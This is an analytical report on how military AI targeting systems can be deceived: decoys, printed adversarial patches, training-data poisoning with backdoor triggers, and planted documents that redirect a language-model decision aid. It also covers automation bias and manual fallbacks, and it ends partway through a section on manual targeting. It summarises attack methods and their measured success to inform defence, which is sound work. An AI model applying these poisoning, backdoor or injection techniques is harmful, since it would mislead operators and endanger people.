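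Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a Washington event in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She called this a "classic unclassified example" and did not mention Russia in that passage. The War Zone took her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but she described only how tyres affect models in general, not why Russia used them or whether they had ever protected a bomber.

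SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* reports that Russia has not explained the tyres. They did not help in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, and SlashGear attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack. A person watching a video feed can still recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that tyres affect some models, but it does not show how much they help in combat.

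Russia has also painted aircraft silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a fake sail, at a naval base. It covered large parts of the hulls of some Black Sea Fleet warships with dark, heat-suppressing paint. According to The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, the paint was very likely meant to break up the ships' silhouettes so that Storm Shadow could not identify them.

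### How a pattern misleads a recognition model

Tyres are a crude change that someone probably found by guessing or by trial and error. With knowledge of the model, an attacker can calculate a change instead. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered in this way. If x is the original image, y its correct label, f the model and L a measure of the model's error, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

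maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε limits the size of the change, usually so that a person would not notice it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known example in which a model recognises a school bus correctly but labels it an ostrich after someone adds faint noise to the picture.

A small change to an image can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 320 by 320 pixels has 307,200. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds up the results to get a "launcher" score. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 3. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.01. Real networks are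 more complicated, but they have a similar weakness.

An enemy in the field cannot normally edit the pixels in someone else's camera, so the change has to be part of the scene. For a printed *adversarial patch*, the limit is on the patch's size, not on how much it changes each pixel. Because the same print must work in many pictures, the attacker maximises the average error over a range of angles, distances and lighting conditions. A pattern that works moderately well in all of them may therefore be better than one that works perfectly in a single view.

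*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) lists three further limits: a printer can't reproduce every colour, a vehicle has only so much flat surface, and distance blurs fine detail. In the paper's set-up, each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. At twice the height, with the same camera, it would be about 18 pixels wide. A camera looking from 60 degrees off vertical would also see a flat roof decal at half its length in one direction.

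In simulation, attacks were less effective when one patch had to cover many views. Separate printable patches, each designed for one of 24 images, succeeded in all 24. A single printable patch designed for every vehicle and view succeeded in 42 per cent of the same images. The separate patches also made the model miss 26 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, against 3 per cent for the single one. A picture of a successful attack may therefore show a patch that would fail in the next frame.

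### Recent tests of printed patterns

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on full-size cars. They trained YOLOv3, an older public detector, on overhead pictures of cars and designed patterns with full knowledge of the trained model. In edited images, a roof patch cut the detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 on a standard scale of 0 to 100. A random pattern on the roof cut it to 20, so covering the roof accounted for much of the drop. Strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence the most, by about 86 per cent.

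Woo and Lee then printed the patterns and filmed three cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. From the building, roof patches of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, even when the cars moved. The ground strips, which had done best in the edited images, reduced it to 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. From the drone in sunlight, the roof patches reduced it to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests. The results show that a printed pattern can affect a detector from the air, but they measure the detector's confidence, not how many cars it missed.

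Shrestha and colleagues found a much weaker effect. In simulation, the success rate against one recognition model was 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres but under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell from 29 per cent when the camera looked almost straight down to zero at angles beyond 60 degrees. They then put a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to similar heights. All 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights failed, and the only success came at closer range. Those 21 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent, so they don't show whether the attack never works at those heights or works only rarely.

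The researchers also compared each patch with an ordinary object of the same size. Against detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles, the ordinary object accounted for half to nine-tenths of the patch's apparent success. Studies that omit this comparison may overstate how much the patch's pattern contributes.

Covering a whole vehicle gives the attacker more surface to alter. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent against three groups of recognition models, using camouflage on a 1:18 scale vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests a simulated vehicle from eight elevation angles and at every two degrees around it, 1,440 views in all, but its physical tests use 1:24 scale vehicles. Such tests cover changes of angle well but provide less evidence about the effects of mud,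 haze and a real drone's optics.

Clothing gives the best results, mostly at closer range. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its patterned clothes evaded a person detector more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The wearers were pedestrians, not soldiers lying in a matching wood, but the result suggests that a pattern made for human eyes may do little against a model. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that drone reconnaissance is harder to evade because viewpoint, posture and light keep changing, but they claim stable results for their own wearable patterns.

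### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something false. It can create a *backdoor*, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a specific trigger appears but behave normally otherwise. For example, a model might recognise tanks reliably but label any tank with a certain small square on it as a truck. Ordinary tests would miss this because none of the test pictures contains the square.

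Military developers are exposed to data poisoning because they have few images of their own and rely on public datasets and ready-made models. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, write that building a military detector without these takes a very long time and is sometimes impossible. They tested whether an attacker could exploit this reliance.

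The team collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small patch into some of the training images and relabeled those images "military truck". They then retrained two public detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and counted how often the patch made the detectors label other objects as trucks.

| Share of training images poisoned | Best success rate, YOLOv3 | Best success rate, YOLOv10 |
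|---|---|---|
| 20% | not tested | 10% |
| 30% | 29% | 39% |
| 40% | 52% | 50% |

These are the best results across nine patch sizes, and no size was consistently better. The attack was also easy to notice. In the case with 52 per cent success, the detector's score on clean images, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 94 to 72. The poisoned models often labelled objects as trucks even without the patch, so the attack probably worked more by degrading the detector with false labels than by training it to respond to the patch.

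Maven's models learned from millions of labelled images, so poisoning 30 per cent of such a collection would take at least 300,000 poisoned images. Liezenga and colleagues call this kind of attack underdeveloped. They warn, however, that researchers have built stealthier attacks, which use less poisoned data and correct labels, against models that only classify whole images. If those methods also worked on object detectors, the danger would be much greater. The dataset Liezenga and colleagues used is small and consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground, so their results don't establish how vulnerable an aerial system would be.

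### False documents

A decision support system that uses a language model typically finds documents that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. These documents could include a planted social media post or a radio message meant for eavesdroppers. A document can also contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had written them.

Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents supplied to guide the model. The case shows that text can redirect such a system, but there is little public evidence on how often a false report would change a targeting recommendation. A summary may add to the risk by removing clues an analyst would use, such as an odd phrase or a doubtful source. If ten posts repeat one invented sighting, a poor summary may present them as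 ten confirmations.

### What decoys do to a list of alerts

Deception doesn't have to work every time, because real targets are rare. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them real targets. It finds 90 per cent of the targets (90) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 objects (99). Although the detector is right about nearly every object, only 90 of its 189 alerts (48 per cent) are correct.

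If the enemy now adds 300 decoys and the detector flags 60 per cent of them, the 180 extra false alerts reduce the share of correct alerts to 24 per cent. The detector still finds the same 90 targets, so a test that counted only those would show no loss. But a force that fired at every alert would use about four shots for each real target it hit instead of two, even if no shot missed. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 31 hours to check them all instead of 16.

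A second sensor can recover much of the loss. The table shows the results if it confirms 90 per cent of the real targets the detector flagged, 10 per cent of the ordinary false alarms, and either 20 per cent of the flagged decoys or, if the enemy improves the decoys, 80 per cent.

| Situation | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, no decoys | 90 | 99 | 48% |
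| Detector alone, 300 decoys | 90 | 279 | 24% |
| Second sensor that confirms 20% of flagged decoys | 81 | 46 | 64% |
| Second sensor that confirms 80% of flagged decoys | 81 | 154 | 34% |

All these rates are illustrative. Adding the second sensor makes the force miss nine more real targets in either case, and it helps much less once the enemy has built decoys to fool that sensor.

### How realistic the attacks are

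Smith and Ingram, of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, doubt that mathematical attacks on models are the main danger. They argue that for an attacker with access to the network, it is often more practical to attack the software around the model than to calculate an adversarial input. Many attacks demonstrated in laboratories also assume that the attacker knows the model's inner workings. An enemy who has stolen that information may also be able to delete a target from the database. Physical decoys, such as a wooden launcher, can be built without any stolen information.

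Much of the evidence supports doubts about whether these attacks would work in practice. Woo and Lee assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of an old detector, and the TNO attack needed an implausible share of the training data. Shrestha and colleagues found that a patch designed against one model often had little effect on others. They also cite earlier physical tests with conflicting results. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the attack was substantially harder than previous work had suggested, while Du and colleagues reported that patches on and near real cars worked against an overhead detector.

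However, a model's details may be easier to obtain than the sceptics assume. Developers often start from a public model, which an attacker can download and study. An attacker may also recover a recognition model from a drone that crashes behind its lines. The camouflage in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* worked against several kinds of model, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which one its opponent uses.

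Attackers have already targeted public sources of models. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, in early 2024, and that more were turning up a year later. These carried ordinary malware rather than backdoors that make a model misidentify tanks, which again supports the sceptics' view of what attackers find practical.

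Counts of attacks on AI outside the laboratory are inconclusive. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites one study that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios and another that recorded 500 attacks. The gap suggests that the studies counted different things. Neither count concerns military targeting, and many attacks go unreported.

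Intrusion also can't replace physical deception in every case. An intruder loses access when the defender fixes the security flaw, while a pattern painted on a roof keeps working until the defender retrains the model or adds another sensor. The two can also work together, since an enemy that steals the model can test patterns on it before painting any trucks.

For now, a force should expect cheap decoys and improvised changes such as added tyres most often, calculated patterns less often, and backdoors least. Ukraine's decoys reportedly drew expensive missiles without anyone having to study a Russian algorithm, and the alert calculation shows how much damage a decoy can do even if it fails 40 per cent of the time. Calculated patterns look most promising at short range, so they may matter sooner for small drones near the front than for high-altitude surveillance.

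### What the defences can do

Combining several types of sensor is the most direct defence against decoys. A colour pattern designed for a camera should have little effect on radar, and a wooden launcher gives off no engine heat. But the staff need a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. If a strike requires two sensors to agree, the enemy can protect a real launcher by hiding it from one of them. If one sensor is enough, a decoy only has to deceive the weaker of the two. Requiring agreement suits most targets because it saves ammunition and reduces mistaken strikes. A force under rocket fire may accept more false alarms.

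Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect to counter poisoning by scanning training images before anyone uses them. The program uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds unusual patches badly. AutoDetect finds the part of each image with the largest rebuilding error and flags the image if that error is well above what clean images produce.

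The researchers measured how often AutoDetect rated a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on the military pictures and 0.97 on each of two large public collections. The researchers needed only 99 clean pictures to set it up for the military collection. However, in its standard setting AutoDetect was close to chance on patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Patches of that size gave the best attack result against YOLOv10 with 30 per cent of the data poisoned, so an attack can still work when its patches are too small for AutoDetect to find reliably. The researchers also don't expect AutoDetect to do well against poisoning that uses no patch.

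False alarms matter less when screening a dataset for poisoned images than in targeting. Suppose a scanner catches 95 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. In a set of 100,000 images with 1,000 poisoned, it would flag 950 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones. Only 16 per cent of its alerts would be right, but the developer could delete every flagged image and lose just 5 per cent of the clean data.

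Smith and Ingram also recommend digital signatures for ready-made models and testing them in isolation. A signature proves that nobody has changed a file since its maker signed it, but not that the maker's training data were clean.

*Adversarial testing* means having a team attack the system before an enemy does. The tests need real objects at realistic distances, and ordinary objects for comparison. They also need capable attackers, since a system may pass only because the attack was weak. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, a model seemed almost immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent, but the rate rose to about 6 per cent after they fixed a fault in their own method.

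Even a well-tested model becomes outdated when the enemy changes how its equipment looks. Moore complained about models that developers update only twice a year. If a force takes six months to teach a model about tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the event, added that a colleague who studies Ukraine thinks models there need to be updated every week because Russian tactics change that often.

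Central Command responded with an experiment called Desert Sentry, which tested whether operators could label new images and retrain a model without an engineer's help. About 100 vendors applied, and the command chose five to give models to five groups of users in October 2024. The users were to grade how easy the models were to use. Moore called the idea a hypothesis that might be wrong. The US Army was also looking for self-service tools, and its Linchpin AI programme was then at an early stage. Both efforts aimed at faster adaptation, and Desert Sentry was not mainly a test of resistance to deception.

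Letting operators retrain models would shorten the time that a trick such as the tyres works, but it would also give the enemy a new way to poison the data. An operator who mistakenly labels a good decoy as a launcher would teach the model to make the same mistake. If the new version went to every unit unchecked, one convincing decoy could mislead the whole force. A central team that tests each update against known decoys would catch some of these errors, but testing would take away some of the speed that makes local retraining attractive.

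## How operators respond when the software is wrong or gone

The damage from an attack on targeting software depends partly on how operators respond. They may accept false coordinates and strike the wrong place, or stop trusting correct coordinates and lose the speed that the force bought the software for.

### Trust and mistrust

| | Operator trusts the software | Operator does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
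| Software is sound | The force gets the speed it planned for, but operators may check less and lose practice in working by hand | The force works slowly for no reason, or someone overrides a correct output |
| Software is compromised | The force strikes the wrong objects and misses real targets, and nobody looks for the cause | The force avoids most of the false outputs but has to work by hand |

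An attacker gains most when staff trust compromised software, because the force then wastes its own ammunition. An attacker can also gain by making staff distrust sound software, which may not require breaking into anything. Suppose a staff can process 40 targets an hour with the software and eight without it. If a false rumour of an intrusion makes them switch it off, they process 32 fewer targets an hour, the same loss as if a missile had destroyed the server.

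Operators can also keep distrusting software after a fault has ended. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research showing that people distrust an AI system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. An attacker might therefore let defenders find a minor intrusion so that they suspect the rest of their systems. The German armed forces grounded their Quantum Systems drones over a false update that never reached the aircraft.

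An attacker would struggle to plant hidden errors in a system and undermine operators' confidence in it at the same time, because hidden errors only mislead operators who still trust the system. The attacker would probably exploit that trust first, then benefit from the doubt once the defenders discovered the intrusion. Attacking confidence would fit Chinese doctrine, which includes psychological warfare in its information confrontation system, but applying this to targeting software is an inference.

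### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output too readily. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong output. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the software gave no alert, for instance when a recognition model misses a camouflaged launcher and nobody looks for it.

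The best-known military case is the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system identified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as enemy missiles, and Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so about 18 per cent hit allied aircraft.

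Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, suspected "unwarranted trust in automation" and a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on the problem, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew's approval adds no judgement. Horowitz and Kahn add that the Army's established practice favoured the automatic settings. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation's training and procedures can build in automation bias.

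Software designers may share the blame with crews. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to the Patriot shootdowns and other accidents. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. If Ding is right, telling operators to be more sceptical would address only part of the problem.

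Operators can also wrongly reject correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Ding lists the accident among those to which poor software development contributed, so the crew's distrust may not fully explain it.

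Patriot air defence crews often have only moments to decide whether to fire, while a headquarters choosing artillery targets may have time to ask for another drone pass. Wood and colleagues caution against generalising across types of system, and that caution applies here. The Patriot evidence shows that trained soldiers can fail to catch a fatal software error, but it doesn't show how often a targeting staff would.

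### Experiments with civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

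People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The figures therefore measure reliance on AI better than they measure error.

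The later study by Kahn and colleagues casts doubt on the 2023 paper's view that there was no reason to expect people who do such work professionally to differ from the public on this task. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52 per cent.

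In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those rates include rounds where the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the statistical model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

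Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, we would expect about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper's count is 516. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

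The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Deferring more to tested software is sensible if the description is accurate, but compromised software keeps its good reputation until someone discovers the attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A long run of correct outputs may therefore make operators more likely to accept the first false ones.

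The cadets were about 22 years old on average and earned a tiny amount of course credit for participating. They judged still pictures with nobody's life at stake, and the design couldn't test errors of omission. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022. The researchers think military education explains the cadets' better results but acknowledge they haven't shown this. The result suggests that trained staff would accept fewer wrong outputs than civilians, but the percentages probably don't apply to an exhausted targeting cell.

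Surveys reach more experienced people but measure attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that American service members question the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-peer. Such doubts might protect them from false outputs or lead them to abandon sound software.

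Reporting on Israel's Lavender, software that searches large databases of suspected combatants, comes closest to direct evidence from targeting staff. Early accounts said operators had only seconds to review each proposed target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, think this was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. The case is disputed, but it raises the possibility that staff might be required to approve outputs they have no time to check, which would let false ones through even if no individual were biased.

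### Losing the skill to work without software

Operators may correctly decide not to trust the software but lack the skill to do its job themselves. The best measurements of this skill loss come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

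Marcin Romańczyk, the doctor who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study covered only 1,443 procedures and did not assign patients at random. A seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,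 a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's result reassuring.

The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Skill loss after some months of using AI is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish how large or common it is.

These comparisons come from medicine, and targeting staff could lose more or less skill. The doctors still handled the instrument and watched the screen while using AI. A staff officer whose software matches weapons to targets may go years without doing that step by hand, although a headquarters can schedule manual practice.

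Aviation is another common comparison. CSET concludes from its case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. That is evidence of misplaced trust rather than lost manual skill, since a pilot may trust the autopilot too much and still fly well by hand.

The closest military evidence on skill loss also comes from Patriot. An Army briefing after the 2003 shootdowns said that Patriot control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing attributed this to the focus of training, not automation, but the case suggests that weapons staff lose skills they don't practise.

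### Recognising false output

If the software stops completely, staff at least know they have a problem. During the Starlink outage of July 2025, Ukrainian drone units knew they had lost their video and could decide whether to fly without it. False output is harder to recognise. A recognition model can give a wrong identification a high confidence score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that militaries generally lack tools that automatically detect AI failures or warn operators when errors are more likely. They also warn that staff may cross-check less because they assume the software has already done so.

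The first sign of a software problem may be a failed strike, but this is weak evidence because strikes fail for many reasons. Suppose the staff think there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the software, and that strikes fail 10 per cent of the time with sound software and 30 per cent with tampered software. One failure should raise their estimate to about 14 per cent, and a second in a row to about 32 per cent. That justifies an investigation, although the software is still about twice as likely to be sound as tampered with. Sound software would also produce about one such pair of failures in every 100 strikes.

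Staff get stronger evidence by comparing the software's output with a source outside the system. They can phone a battery and ask where it is, or compare a drone's original video with the label on the map. If the second source draws on the same database, it may repeat the same error.

Checking a random sample can show that someone has altered the data but won't find every false record. If 20 of 2,000 records are false, checking 100 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the staff would have to check about 280, which would take one person about 23 hours at five minutes each. A staff with less time should start with the records that the next few strikes rely on.

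### Ordering the switch

The staff can't wait for certainty before they switch to manual work. Let *p* be the probability that the software is compromised, *B* the cost of giving up sound software and *C* the extra harm from continuing to use compromised software. Switching makes sense when

p × C > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + C)

If continuing with compromised software would do four times as much harm as giving up sound software, the staff should switch once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. Two failed strikes in a row would be enough in the example above. Under heavy attack, the loss of speed might do as much harm as the false outputs, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The same evidence can therefore justify giving up the software on a quiet day but not during an enemy assault. Nobody can measure these harms precisely in a battle, but commanders can discuss them beforehand.

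Units also need to decide who may halt a strike or stop using the software. An operator who sees something wrong should be able to hold a single strike without asking permission, because the delay usually does little harm. Taking a whole headquarters off the software affects every unit that headquarters supports, so the commander or a named deputy should make that decision. If any user could make it, an attacker would only have to frighten one person to shut the software off. Reserving it for a distant general is also risky, because the false strikes might continue while the staff tried to reach them.

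A commander could also keep the software running but require an independent source for every target until the investigation ends. This slows targeting somewhat but preserves the staff's access to the map and messages, which may still be reliable.

Targets already in the queue need separate rules. Suppose 60 are waiting when the staff lose confidence in the software. Four people rechecking them at five minutes each would take 75 minutes. A bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there, but a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be more than 60 kilometres away. Rechecking in queue order would waste time on targets that have already moved. The staff should first halt orders that have already reached the firing units, preferably over a link that doesn't depend on the suspect software. Then they can check the most important targets they still have a chance of hitting.

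The US Army's May 2026 exercise with simulated cyber attacks might have tested some of this, but the Army's account doesn't show whether the staff noticed false data, how long they took to switch or what they did with waiting targets. A useful test would have to surprise the staff. It would also need runs in which the software worked correctly but the staff had reason to doubt it, to measure how often they stopped using it unnecessarily.

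### Mistakes by staffs without AI

Defenders of the software can reply that people make serious targeting mistakes without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Officers also receive more information than they have time to check. Software that compares sources quickly could catch contradictions that a tired analyst would miss.

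Some evidence suggests that software can help less experienced users. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of procedures while using AI, up from 31.9 per cent before, but the experienced doctors showed no significant change. For targeting, the public figures from the war with Iran include the number of strikes but not the number of mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could either reduce or increase harm to civilians, depending on how well leaders introduce and supervise it.

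Even if sound software halves the error rate, an attack can cancel the benefit. Suppose staff working by hand make mistakes on 4 per cent of 1,000 targets, or 40, and the software cuts this to 2 per cent, or 20. If an attacker compromises the software while it handles 100 of those targets and raises its error rate on them to 22 per cent, the total returns to 40. If the staff notice after 50 of the 100 targets and the software is repaired at once, the total is 30, and half of the benefit remains.

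## Targeting without automation and what it can deliver

Staff who stop using suspect software need another way to find targets and direct fire. In *non-automated targeting*, people find, locate and rank the targets, calculate the firing data and pass the orders themselves, using tools that do no processing, such as printed maps and tables. A *non-automated fallback* consists of the people, training, tools and procedures that let a force do this at short notice.

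Armies are often vague about what they mean by targeting without automation. *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains Allow* (Blackman, 2020), a thesis by a US Army artillery officer, found that the artillery had no accepted definition of "degraded operations" and no standard for how well a unit should perform them. People may also call an arrangement manual when it still relies on a computer.

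The Army's artillery has a handheld backup computer, the Centaur, which can calculate firing data if AFATDS, the main artillery system, fails. It needs no network or satellite signal, but it calculates from whatever numbers the operator types in, and a crew that knows only the Centaur cannot calculate firing data when its battery dies. An offline copy of the targeting software protects less, because it keeps the same models and data, including any that an intruder altered before the link dropped. A person who approves the software's proposals is a fallback only if they could also produce proposals without it, because when the software fails there are none to approve.

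### From full automation down to paper

| Step | How the work gets done | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full system | Software finds and ranks targets and proposes weapons; a person approves | Sensors, links, servers, satellite signals, current data |
| 2. Local copy | The same software runs on the unit's own computers | Power, sound software, the last data received |
| 3. Separate computers | People retype data from one machine into another or work in spreadsheets | Power, careful typing, some kind of link |
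| 4. Charts and radio | People plot and calculate by hand and give orders by radio | Printed maps and tables, trained staff, a working radio |
| 5. Paper, wire and sight | Orders go by field telephone or messenger, or gunners aim at what they can see | Printed maps and tables, trained staff, more time |

Only the last two steps are not automated. A headquarters that switches from Maven to Excel and PowerPoint, which have been used for much of American strike planning, is only at step 3. Malware that spreads through the office network could then disable this fallback too.

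A force that loses some automation rarely has to switch straight to the most manual method. The Army's 2019 training circular for artillery, which Blackman analyses, distinguishes three kinds of conditions. Equipment works badly in *degraded* conditions, while satellite navigation and satellite communications are intermittent in *disrupted* conditions and absent in *denied* ones. The circular also gives gun crews four ways to carry out a fire mission. Normally the howitzer's own computer works and exchanges data with AFATDS. If that link fails, the computer still helps the crew aim. If the computer fails, the crew uses optical sights and a reference point. In an emergency, without those sights set up, the crew aligns the gun using a surveying instrument or another gun that is already aligned.

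### A fire mission by hand

The launcher in the earlier example stood thirty kilometres behind the front, where no observer on the ground could see it. Without drones, radar or reports from patrols, a force targeting by hand would probably never learn it was there. Suppose instead that the launcher drives forward and parks four kilometres from an observer on a ridge.

The observer takes a compass bearing, judges the distance and marks the spot on a map. A one-degree error in the bearing moves the mark about 70 metres sideways, while misjudging the distance by 10 per cent moves it 400 metres. A good observer does better by matching features around the launcher, such as a bend in the road or the corner of a wood, to the map. The observer then reports the target's location and description by voice.

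The report goes to a *fire direction centre*, the small team that turns a target's location into instructions for the guns. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, an older manual for observers, describes the observer, the centre and the guns as one team joined by communications. In the centre, a soldier plots the target on a *firing chart*, a scaled sheet that already shows the battery's position, and measures the range and direction from the battery to the target. Printed *firing tables* give the barrel's elevation for that range, and the team corrects for wind, air temperature and the ammunition. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *FM 6-40/MCWP 3-1.6.19* sets out the whole calculation. It dates from the 1990s, and the Army issued a newer manual on the subject in 2016.

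A second soldier repeats the plot, and the two compare results before anyone gives the guns an order. Suppose one plot in 50 contains a serious mistake and the second soldier catches nine out of ten of these. Over 100 missions, the number of bad orders reaching the guns falls from two to 0.2. The check works because the second soldier starts again from the observer's report. Someone who only read over the first soldier's answer would catch fewer mistakes.

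The first shell may still miss by a long way. The observer reports how far off it landed and in which direction, the centre corrects the data, and the guns fire again. This corrects for errors in the map, the weather data and the chart all at once, because the observer measures their combined effect. But it takes time and warns the target. If the first order takes five minutes and each of three corrections takes 90 seconds, nearly ten minutes have passed, and a moving launcher is far away. Fire direction by hand therefore suits bridges, depots, dug-in troops and other stationary targets.

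Setting up the charts also takes time. According to Blackman, the 2016 manual tells units to prepare the charts as a backup while they improve their position, and states that this should not slow the automated set-up. That order is usually sensible, but if the computers fail in the first minutes after a battery arrives, the charts may not be ready.

### Target lists, overlays and stars

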